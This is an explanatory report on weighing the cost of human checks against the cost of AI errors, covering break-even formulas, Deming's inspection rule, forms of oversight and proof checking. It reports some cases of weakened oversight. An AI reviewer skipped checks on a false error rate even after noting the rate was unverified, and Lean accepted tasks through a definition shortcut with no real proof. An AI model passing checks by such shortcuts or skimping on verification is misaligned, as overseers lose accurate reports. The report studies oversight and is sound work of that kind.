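# When AI output needs a human check: weighing the cost of checking against the cost of error

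## What it means to check an AI's work

In a human check of an AI system's work, a person examines an output or proposed action before it takes effect and can correct or stop it. AI systems now produce text, code and decisions faster than the people responsible can read them, so organisations have to choose which items to check. This means weighing the time spent checking work that needs no changes against the risk of releasing unchecked errors under the organisation's name.

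Imagine an office that uses one AI system for four kinds of work. The system drafts marketing copy. It reads incoming invoices and enters the supplier, the amount and the account into the payment software. It proposes clauses for contracts with customers, and it writes long research memos that managers use when they decide whether to enter a new market. The office has a few reviewers, all with other duties, and they cannot read everything. (They could skim everything, which is a different matter.)

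How the reviewers should spend their hours depends on four quantities.

The *error rate*, p, is the probability that an output of a given kind is wrong before anyone checks it. For invoices, it is the share that the system enters with the wrong amount or account. How outputs are grouped matters because typed invoices from regular suppliers and photographed handwritten ones may have very different error rates, which a single figure for all invoices would not show. The office also needs a standard for what counts as wrong. Marketing copy is wrong if it promises a discount the company does not offer, but not if it is merely dull.

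The *detection rate*, d, is the probability that a check catches an error when there is one. A reviewer who compares an invoice with the system's entry will probably see a wrong amount. But she could read an entire research memo without learning that a cited report contradicts the sentence citing it, because she would have to open the report to find out. If the memo leaves out an important competitor, she will notice only if she already knows the market.

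The *cost of checking*, c, is the time, money and delay that one check takes. Checking marketing copy takes minutes, a contract clause takes part of a lawyer's morning, and a memo might take days if the reviewer follows up the sources. Delay matters even when the reviewer's time is cheap, because an invoice waiting for review can miss an early-payment discount.

The *cost of error*, L, is the loss when a wrong output goes uncaught. A clumsy sentence in an advertisement costs next to nothing. A contract without a liability limit may cost nothing for years, then cost more than all the invoice errors the office has ever made.

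The error rate alone doesn't determine which work to check. In this office, the AI may make the most mistakes in marketing copy, where they are nearly harmless, while the contract clauses are worth a morning of the lawyer's time even though they are usually right. Each kind of work has its own break-even error rate, above which a check saves more than it costs, and that rate depends on the other three quantities.

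Two of the quantities, c and d, depend on the people doing the checking as well as on the documents. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh (2026) uses the term *verification burden* for the time and mental energy people spend working out whether an AI's output is accurate and appropriate. The burden is partly cognitive, because someone checking a memo doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error would be or what it would look like, and so has no obvious point at which to stop, whereas someone writing a memo generally knows when it is good enough. Checking also takes time, since any error found has to be corrected and the work rechecked. Finally, it is hard to stay motivated, because a check may find nothing wrong, and people gradually become less vigilant when a system usually performs well.

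That last point means the four quantities can't safely be treated as fixed and separate. If the office buys a better AI system and p falls, d may fall too, because the reviewers have got used to finding nothing wrong. Feigh compares checking AI output to supervising a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears no responsibility for the result. She argues that checking takes different skills from writing, and that good writers may lack them. She also argues that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted output should give them the time, training and authority to verify it.

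### Four activities that share a name

"Human oversight" is a broader term than "human check". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when they need to, and they succeed if harm becomes less likely and less severe. At least four activities in the imaginary office fit that definition, and they work quite differently.

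One way to check an AI's work is to review the finished output. For example, a lawyer might read the full text of a proposed clause before it goes to the customer.

Approving a proposed action is a check used with AI *agents*, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Before the invoice system pays a supplier, a clerk clicks yes or no. He often has only a one-line summary to judge from, and he may have to make dozens of these decisions a day.

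If payments go out without the clerk clicking to approve them, he is watching a running system. He can see the payments on a screen and halt them with a button.

Auditing a sample afterwards means checking some of last month's paid invoices. This is too late to stop a wrong payment, but the office may get the money back, and the audit can lead someone to fix the system.

Checking outputs and approving actions are human checks in the strict sense, because both happen before anything takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person who must approve to a gate, since nothing goes through without her, and a person who watches to a switch, since the system produces its results by default and she can only divert them. Engineers have long ranked automation by how much authority the machine has. On that scale, a computer that acts if the human approves sits one step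 below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the nature of the human's role. For example, payments stop when a clerk who must approve them goes to lunch, but if his job is only to watch them, they all go through while he is away.

Even if the office holds its invoices all week and releases them only after a Friday review, Baum and Laux class that review with real-time supervision because the reviewer can intervene before the payments take effect. An audit of payments already made can change only how the system behaves in future.

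A gate is often the safer arrangement, but it protects nobody if the person at the gate approves everything, which is usually called *rubber-stamping*. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. Baum and Laux also conclude that an attentive person at a switch can protect people better than a bored one at a gate.

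Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, similarly requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but does not require a person to inspect every output. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should have led to its rejection. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk. Only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, must two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. These duties have not yet taken effect; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for one group of high-risk systems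 and 2 August 2028 for the other.

People move from one activity to another, sometimes without deciding to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "approver" and "observer" as separate roles a user can take towards an agent, and experienced users seem to drift from the first to the second. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a study by the AI company Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent were more inclined to let it run without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. Counting approvals would make these users look careless, although they may be supervising the agent well.

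### What can happen to a case

In this report, a *case* is a single invoice, clause, draft or memo. The office has four choices for each case: accept the AI's output as it stands, have a person check the output, do the work without the AI, or decline the case.

Discussions of oversight mostly concern whether to accept or check the AI's work, but the other two options are sometimes better. Suppose a customer wants an unusual indemnity clause. To check the AI's version, the lawyer would have to think through the whole arrangement herself, and by then she could have written the clause. The AI has saved her little work, and its draft may have influenced how she understands the deal. The AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it.

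Declining a request is the option people most easily forget when AI can produce the work so easily. Before the office had the AI system, it would have turned down a request for a memo on foreign tax law that none of its staff knew, because nobody could write one. The system can now write the memo in minutes, but nobody in the office can tell whether it is right. If a wrong memo would cause a large loss and no outside expert is available at a sensible price, the office should keep declining such requests.

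*Routing* is deciding, for each case, whether to accept the AI's output, send it to a person, or keep the AI out of it. Usually someone writes a rule in advance, such as paying small invoices from known suppliers at once and sending the rest to a clerk. Writing that rule is a form of oversight that Baum and Laux call anticipatory, because a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaved. It may well be the office's most consequential oversight, because it determines which cases reviewers never see.

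A rule can select cases for a human check in two ways. *Targeted review* means checking the cases where a check is expected to do the most good, such as large invoices from new suppliers. A *random audit* means checking cases drawn by chance to estimate the error rate of all cases. Targeted review will normally catch more of the costly errors for the same hours of work. But a clerk who checks only large invoices from new suppliers will not notice if small invoices from old suppliers start to contain errors.

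### Where the ideas come from

The oldest source is factory inspection. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) used probability theory to work out how a buyer could keep out bad lots of a product with as little inspection as possible. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US national standards institute (NIST), the American military first applied such sampling to bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have used them all up, and testing none would have risked failures in battle. A standard for metal coatings from ASTM, which publishes technical standards, still recommends sampling when inspection is expensive and a missed defect is not serious, which amounts to comparing c with L. It also recommends sampling when inspecting every piece is so tiring and boring that inspectors make mistakes, which concerns d.

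The *reject option* comes from pattern recognition. In work from 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters, the engineer C. K. Chow asked when a machine should withhold its answer on a doubtful character instead of guessing. He assumed that a rejected character takes some work to handle and that a misread one does more harm.

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the remaining human job harder, because the operator has to step in at difficult moments with less practice than before. Two years later, David Woods described what Feigh calls the responsibility-authority double bind, in which the automation has the authority in practice but the human keeps the responsibility.

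The term *scalable oversight* comes from AI safety research. Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for the problem of training a system whose behaviour takes too much time or money for people to evaluate often. It now covers methods that help people supervise AI work they could not judge well or quickly on their own.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

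Software companies met the problem early, because programmers took up AI quickly and already had a habit of checking each other's work. A programmer proposes a change in a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before the change joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated reviewers made up much of the shortfall.

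It is not clear that this did harm. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that programmers later reversed, so perhaps the company mostly gave up checks that were not worth making. But reversals are a crude measure, because they miss slow-growing defects and code that nobody understands any more. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and had no limit on its spending, so the shift there was probably faster than average, though its direction looks more general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which tracks open-source AI projects, reports that human reviewers have been writing fewer comments per line of changed code, whether or not the change shows traces of AI.

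The figures for other office work are less reliable. *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026), from the accounting-software company Sage, reports that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs, which Sage calls the "verification tax". The figure comes from a telephone survey of 2,275 senior finance decision-makers, which Sage commissioned from the research firm IDC. Sage sells software on the promise that its outputs are easy to trace, so it gains from a high figure. The figure also includes time spent defending outputs to colleagues, which is not the same as checking them. Feigh thinks the research so far does not establish a universal tax of this kind, only that the speed of producing output is an incomplete measure of productivity.

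Some organisations apply one rule to everything. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. The same paper cites guidelines from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and from the Debian operating-system project that require human review of every pull request. Either rule saves an organisation from having to estimate p, d, c and L, but neither would suit the imaginary office, whose marketing copy and contract clauses need different treatment. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. They write that it is an open question how to allocate the human attention that remains.

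## When a check pays for itself

Suppose the office pays each invoice exactly as the AI system entered it. If an entry is wrong with probability p, and a wrong entry costs L, the office loses an average of p × L per invoice.

Suppose a clerk checks the entry first. The office pays c for the check whether or not the entry is wrong. If there is an error, the clerk misses it with probability 1 − d, so the average loss falls from p × L to p × (1 − d) × L. Including the check, the average cost per invoice is c + p × (1 − d) × L.

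The check pays if this second total is lower than the first. Taking p × (1 − d) × L away from both leaves a short rule:

p × d × L > c

The left side is the average saving from a check, which is the chance of an error times the chance of catching it (d) times the loss avoided (L). Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, c ÷ (d × L), where c is the cost of a check. If the AI gets 2% of invoices wrong, the clerk catches 70% of the errors and a wrong payment costs $500, a $3 check saves $7 on average. The break-even error rate is just under 0.9%.

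Since p can't be more than 1, a check that costs more than d × L is never worth making, however bad the AI's work is. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves a version of this for software that reads bank statements and invoices. If reviewers leave enough errors behind and their time costs enough, accepting the software's reading without review is cheaper at any level of accuracy. Lonkar also concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a form, because fields differ in how much an error costs and how well reviewers catch it.

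### Leaving out the detection rate

Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells estimates of AI losses, criticises a simpler test in common use, which compares the cost of a check (c) with the probability of an error times the loss it would cause (p × L). Using this test means assuming that the reviewer catches every error. If she misses one, the total cost is the full loss plus the cost of the check.

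The overstatement can be large. Suppose p × L is $10 and a check costs $4. The simple test shows a gain of $6. If the reviewer catches half the errors, the saving is $5 and the real gain is $1, because she costs the same however many errors she misses. (Kovrr's post then makes a slip of its own. Its rule for choosing cases compares d × L with c and leaves out p, so it would recommend checking nearly everything.)

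### Repairs and false alarms

When the clerk catches an error, someone has to fix it. If the fix costs r, catching the error saves L − r instead of L.

The clerk may also stop an invoice that was correct. Let f be the share of correct invoices she wrongly stops, and a the cost of each false alarm, which might include a call to the supplier and a lost discount. Only correct invoices can produce false alarms, and they make up 1 − p of the total. The fuller rule is:

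p × d × (L − r) > c + (1 − p) × f × a

If a repair costs $40 and the clerk wrongly stops one correct invoice in twenty, at a cost of $30 each time, the saving drops from $7 to $6.44 and the cost rises from $3 to $4.47. The check still pays, but the gain falls from $4 to about $2. If she wrongly stopped one correct invoice in eight, the check would lose money.

A reviewer who overrules correct answers can make the work worse even if her time is free. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. In their set-up the reviewer's answer replaces the model's, so review raises accuracy only if she is right more often than the model on the cases she receives. For one set of cases they calculated that she would need to be right 93% of the time. Consistent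 with this, when they varied the reviewer's accuracy, review began to raise overall accuracy at a point between 90% and 95%.

In the same study, one system has two break-even error rates. Yu and colleagues assume that missing a dangerously warm day costs as much as 100 reviews, while a false warning costs as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" is therefore worth checking if its chance of error is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" if its chance of error is above 33%.

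### The four tasks

The table applies the simple rule to the office's four kinds of work, with repairs and false alarms set to zero. The figures are invented.

| Task | p | d | L | c | Average loss if unchecked (p × L) | Average saving from a check (p × d × L) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing draft | 5% | 0.8 | $20 | $2 | $1 | $0.80 | 12.5% |
| Invoice | 2% | 0.7 | $500 | $3 | $10 | $7 | 0.9% |
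| Contract clause | 4% | 0.5 | $20,000 | $150 | $800 | $400 | 1.5% |
| Research memo | 20% | 0.3 | $5,000 | $400 | $1,000 | $300 | 26.7% |

Checking a marketing draft costs $2 and saves 80 cents, so it doesn't pay. Better reviewers wouldn't change this, since even one who caught every error would save only $1 a draft.

Invoices and contract clauses are both worth checking. The lawyer misses half the errors in the clauses, but her check still saves the office $400 and costs $150 of her time.

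The memo is the most likely of the four to be wrong, but checking it loses money. The reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, so $400 of checking saves $300. This is the only task where leaving out d would reverse the decision, because under the simple test the $400 check would appear to save $1,000.

An unchecked memo costs the office an average of $1,000 in errors, while a checked one costs $1,100, counting the check and the errors that still get through. Using the memos unread is cheaper, but it is still a bad option, so the office should ask whether to use the AI for memos at all.

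That depends on the alternatives. If a memo is worth less than $1,000 to the managers, they are better off without one. If they need one, they could ask an analyst to write it. Suppose she gets 5% of her memos wrong, for an average loss of $250 per memo. Then she is the better choice if she can write one for less than $750, even if the AI's memo is free. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, similarly compares the cost of checking with the cost of doing the work. When checking is much cheaper, as when software copies fields from a form, a tool pays for itself even if people check everything. It doesn't when the work is mostly judgement, because checking then costs nearly as much as deciding.

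The office could also try to improve the check. The check would pay for itself if the reviewer caught more than 40% of the errors, or if she could do the same job for less than $300.

Nobody in a real office would know these figures exactly, but the rule still shows how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. If the other figures stay the same, checking invoices pays until the detection rate falls to 0.3 or the cost of an error falls to about $214. If the manager is sure that a wrong payment costs at least $300, it doesn't matter much whether the true figure is $400 or $600.

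*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) applies this approach to payment fraud, but solves for the cost of a review instead of the error rate. Its formula finds the cost per review at which automation and reviewing every payment are equally worthwhile. Automation saves reviews and blocks some fraud that reviewers would have missed, but it also lets through fraud they would have caught and causes trouble by blocking honest customers.

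### When there aren't enough hours

So far the office has checked everything that passes the test. Suppose that in one week it has 12 contract clauses and 800 invoices. Checking them all would cost $4,200, but the office has only $3,000 to spend.

An office with $3,000 to spend on checking should rank the work by the saving per dollar spent. Checking a clause costs $150 and saves $400, or $2.67 per dollar, while checking an invoice costs $3 and saves $7, or $2.33 per dollar. The office should therefore check all 12 clauses for $1,800 and spend the remaining $1,200 on 400 invoices, which saves $7,600. If it checked all the invoices first, it would have money left for only four clauses and would save $7,200.

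Half the invoices now go unchecked, although each of them passes the test. Because reviewers are scarce, their time is worth more than their wages. One more dollar spent on checking would save $2.33, so an hour that costs the office $30 in wages is worth $70. As long as unchecked invoices remain, reviewers should not spend that hour on a check that saves less than $70. The office should hire another competent reviewer if it can find one for $30 an hour.

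The higher price raises every break-even error rate. If each dollar spent on checking must save $2.33, the lawyer's $150 check has to save at least $350, so the break-even rate for clauses rises from 1.5% to 3.5%. A batch of standard clauses with a 3% error rate would be worth checking in an ordinary week, but not in this one.

This assumes the office can move its money freely between the two kinds of work. If the clerk can't judge contracts and the lawyer has no spare time, each has a separate budget and price.

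Yu and colleagues prove that when reviews are limited to a fixed number, the best policy is to review the cases with the largest expected net savings and stop early if no remaining case is worth reviewing. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before it, so doubling the number of reviewers normally yields less than twice the benefit.

Reviewing a draft also delays other work more when the team is busier. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts while other tasks wait. In their formula, the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. That factor is 1 at 50% of capacity, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

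Bartolucci and Vivo find that overloaded reviewers are right, by this accounting, to let more drafts through unchecked and to spend less time on the ones they check. But the errors they miss may later create more work for the same team. AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing its drafts and fixing the missed errors take less human time in total than doing the work by hand.

### Cook's chart

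In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, from July 2025, the consultant John D. Cook draws a chart with the cost of errors on the horizontal axis and the cost of validation on the vertical axis. Image generation goes in the bottom left corner, since mistakes usually matter little and a person can see at a glance whether a picture looks right. Text-to-speech goes somewhere in the bottom half, further right if listeners expect a human voice. Code could go anywhere, depending on who asks for it and what it is for.

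The top right, where errors are serious and checking is expensive, is the place to avoid. For work that falls there, Cook advises reducing either the cost of error or the cost of checking. This is sensible advice, though his consultancy offers it as a service.

The chart's axes are L and c, which are enough to calculate c ÷ L, the break-even error rate for a reviewer who catches every error. Because the chart leaves out p and d, readers can't tell from it whether the AI's actual error rate is above break-even, or how far to adjust the break-even rate for a reviewer who misses some errors.

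In the imaginary office, clauses and memos would both be near the top right of the chart, which gives no reason to treat them differently. Yet checking a clause returns $2.67 per dollar, while checking a memo returns 75 cents. Cook discusses the missing quantities in his text. He notes that everything has an error rate and that AI errors tend to be plausible. For example, a system asked for the capital of Illinois might answer Chicago, but it wouldn't answer Seattle. That is a reason to expect low detection rates, at least from reviewers who don't know the subject.

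### Inspecting everything or nothing

Manufacturers faced the same decision with parts from suppliers. *Out of the Crisis* (1986), by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, gives a rule for it, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains with Deming's examples. The rule uses the cost of inspecting one part (k1) and the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product with a bad part in it (k2). The factory should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below.

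Deming assumed that the factory deals with one kind of part, has replacements available, and tests every finished product. He also assumed that a product fails the test if and only if the part is bad. The factory will therefore find every bad part, and only has to choose between finding it early for k1 and late for k2. It has to buy a replacement either way, so the replacement's price doesn't affect the choice. This gives the break-even error rate with d equal to 1.

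In one of his examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and repairing a television cost $30, so testing would break even if 1% of the circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the company lost nearly 30 cents on each circuit, or almost $18 on a television with 60 of them. In a department store, a check cost 25 cents and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so one mistake per thousand transactions was enough to justify checking them all.

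Inspecting a part changes the expected cost by k1 − p × k2, which is the same for every part. The best policy is therefore to inspect every part or none, rather than, say, a third of them. If inspection lowers the expected cost, inspecting a third of the parts captures only a third of the possible saving. If it raises the expected cost, the factory should inspect none. The number inspected makes no difference only when p is exactly at the break-even rate.

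The result still holds if inspectors miss some errors, as long as they miss them independently of one another. Each inspection then saves less, but still saves the same amount as the others. The result also requires that the total cost be the sum of separate costs for each item, and that the quality of one item give no information about the quality of another.

The condition about costs does not hold for the office because its budget is fixed, which is why it ended up checking half its invoices. The condition also fails when reviewers tire, because they catch less on their hundredth check of the day than on their tenth.

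The condition about information probably fails more often with AI. Suppose a supplier sends 50 invoices in a new layout. The system has a 2% chance of misreading the layout and getting all 50 wrong; otherwise it gets all 50 right. The average error rate is still 2%, so following the simple rule still means checking every invoice, at a cost of $150.

But now a single error is enough to warn the clerk about the whole batch. If the batch is bad, paying it costs $25,000, and her first check has a 70% chance of revealing the problem. That check is worth $350. If she finds nothing, the second is worth about $106, the third $32 and the fourth $10. The fifth is worth less than the $3 it costs, so she should stop after four. (This assumes that she can correct the batch for free once she knows, and that missing an error on one invoice doesn't make her likelier to miss it on the next.)

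When items are independent, a small sample does little to stop bad ones. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) considers a supplier that delivers 1,000 parts a day and has had three bad parts in its last million. An uninspected delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding no defects raises this to 99.7%, and inspecting 760 with the same result raises it to 99.9%. But one bad part from such a supplier is strong evidence that something has changed at its factory, and Baudin would then inspect every part until the problem is solved.

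SPC for Excel warns that even when Deming's rule calls for "no inspection", a factory must still inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Papadakis, an inspection specialist who compared the rule with several cases from manufacturing, also treats stability as a critical assumption. In those cases practice followed the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but in several of the cases that hadn't happened after a long time.

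An AI system's error rate can change overnight, for example if its vendor updates the model. The office could then be following a rule based on an outdated error rate.

### Checking part of a document

Deming's inspector either tests a circuit or doesn't, but someone reviewing a long memo can also check just a few of its figures. Lijo (2026) asks how much checking is best in that case in *Counting the Bandages*.

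The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. It saved him 44 seconds, but one morning he spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo argues that studies of AI at work often measure the time saved but not the time spent fixing errors, because a worker who skips the checking looks faster.

Lijo reworks the results of an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen to be just beyond the abilities of the AI model GPT-4. Consultants working without it took about 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Dividing the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate gives about 47 minutes, so using the AI saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less time than that.

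In Lijo's model of checking, a draft contains at most one error that matters, and the reviewer looks for it at a steady rate without knowing where it is. If the average time to find an error is κ minutes, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The first few minutes are therefore the most productive. The reviewer should continue until another minute of looking saves less than a minute of later trouble, counting the cost of error in minutes too. The best checking time is

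V = κ × ln(p ÷ p†), where p† = κ ÷ (L − r)

and if p is below p†, she shouldn't check at all.

Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes. Then p† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each one. If the office gets a better AI system and only 1% are wrong, she should spend less than a minute on each.

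In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in them. The tenfold better system saves a lot of time but doesn't improve the finished work, because the reviewer rationally checks less, enough to fully offset the improvement. The finished work gets better only when the error rate falls below p†, checking becomes easier, or the office takes errors more seriously. This exact result depends on the steady search, and Lijo finds that with other search patterns the share of missed errors drifts as the AI improves.

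Lijo tested some of this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. It checked short briefs against the quarterly filings of three companies. Each brief had nine figures, three per company, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer was told to count 3 minutes for each figure it looked up and 600 minutes for each error it missed. Checking all nine figures counted as 27 minutes and caught every planted error, so a full check saved time on average if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

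When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, its behaviour changed close to that threshold. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. Overall, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews.

That isn't quite the best policy, because partial checks had some value. When Lijo limited the reviewer to one lookup, it caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as checking a random figure would have caught. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup takes 3 minutes and saves 0.05 × 0.32 × 600 = 9.6 minutes, a gain of 6.6. A full check takes 27 minutes and saves 30, a gain of 3. At 10%, the full check is clearly better. So the reviewer lost a few minutes per brief, and only when the error rate was near the threshold.

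False information about the error rate did much more damage. Lijo gave the reviewer a set of briefs of which 30% were wrong, but told it that the rate was 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked nothing up, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, none did. By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief but lost the client 135 minutes. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews it noted that the rate was unverified, then checked nothing.

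It is unclear how much of this applies to people. Lijo tested a single model whose instructions stated the costs, and people reviewing memos rarely have that information. But the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked at a line that exposed it, so all the damage came from not looking. Office staff who are told the AI is nearly always right might also skip checks and miss errors.

### What the rule takes for granted

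To apply the rule, the office must know p, d, c and L. It can measure c by timing the checks, but it sees only the errors that someone catches. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that these average p × d per output, while p × (1 − d) go unseen. In the imaginary office, 200 of 1,000 memos are wrong, and the reviewers find 60. If they became less careful and found only 30, the office might think the AI had improved.

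If the office has to guess the error rate, it should guess high. In Lijo's example, the office loses up to 33.5 minutes per draft if it overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold, but only about 7 if it underestimates it tenfold.

The rule also treats errors as independent. One misread layout can cause errors throughout a batch, as with the 50 invoices, and Lonkar lists correlated errors as a complication that a practical version may need to include. The AI and the reviewer can also make the same mistake, for instance if both read a smudged 3 as an 8. In that case, d is lowest for exactly the errors the AI makes.

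Finally, the rule assumes that the reviewer's effort is fixed, so d doesn't change with how much work she has or how rarely she finds an error. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that promotions that left patent examiners with fewer hours per application led them to search less and grant more patents, which were less valid on average. If the office gives its lawyer twice as many clauses to read in the same morning, she will probably catch fewer than half the errors, and each check will save less than $400.

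## What makes an output cheap or costly to check

The AI system in the imaginary office writes a research memo in minutes, but a reviewer may need days to follow up its sources. The cost of checking an output is separate from the cost of producing it. AI has made many kinds of work much cheaper to produce, but that alone does not make them cheaper to check.

Checking costs can be compared only between checks that catch the same share of errors. A reviewer might skim a memo in two minutes and miss most of its errors, so the useful figure is the cost of catching a fixed share, such as nine in ten.

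Checking to that standard takes much less work than producing an answer when the checker can judge the answer without retracing the steps that led to it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 is right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this "easy verification" and give protein folding and mathematical proofs as examples. The unusual indemnity clause is at the other extreme, because the office's lawyer can judge it only by thinking through the whole arrangement herself.

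### Proofs and programs

Some outputs come with a test that gives a definite yes or no. The strictest such test is a computer check of a proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, proofs are written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean and verify it. An OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Nobody had to read the argument line by line to know that it was valid, which helps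 because AI-written proofs can be miserable to read. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who used AI on related problems, called the first one he was sent "the most horrendous I have ever read".

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the kernel checks proofs, not statements. A definition may differ from the intended one, or a theorem may rest on conditions that nothing can meet, in which case it is true but applies to nothing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one project Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because a shortcut in a definition let them pass without a real proof.

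The same problem came up, in a milder form, with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Five outside experts agreed to examine the proof. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and they finished by 25 November. A computer had already settled whether the proof was valid, but the experts found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on, which no proof checker could have detected.

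The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, but they can still be long. *Lean Atlas* (2026), which presents a tool for this kind of review, gives the example of a theorem about Brownian motion (a mathematical model of random movement). The theorem's meaning depends on 227 definitions and statements, which the tool finds automatically but a person has to read.

Programmers write a weaker kind of test, a small program that runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. These tests take seconds to run, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. The office's payment software could pass all its tests and still pay a supplier twice when the same invoice arrives by post and by email. Someone has to read the code to find what the tests leave out and to judge whether the change was a good idea.

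He and colleagues give some idea of how much work that reading takes. They followed 802 developers at the company whose chief technology officer had asked for double the output. By the end of the study, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. They compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. These changes drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. Their median length was 66 lines, against 41 for other changes.

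The 20% is elapsed time, so it includes hours when nobody was looking at the change, and developers may have used AI for different kinds of work. But these figures give no evidence that a change took less effort to review because it took less effort to write.

A test that occasionally passes a wrong answer is fine when most answers are right, but it can be nearly useless when right answers are rare. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 solutions to a hard problem and 10 of them work. If the test passes all 10 but also wrongly passes 1% of the others, it lets through about 100 failures, and only about one in eleven accepted solutions works. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows that AI systems searching for new knowledge face this problem as the easy discoveries run out. A test whose false-acceptance rate was harmless early on can later let in wrong results faster than right ones.

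### What the checker already knows

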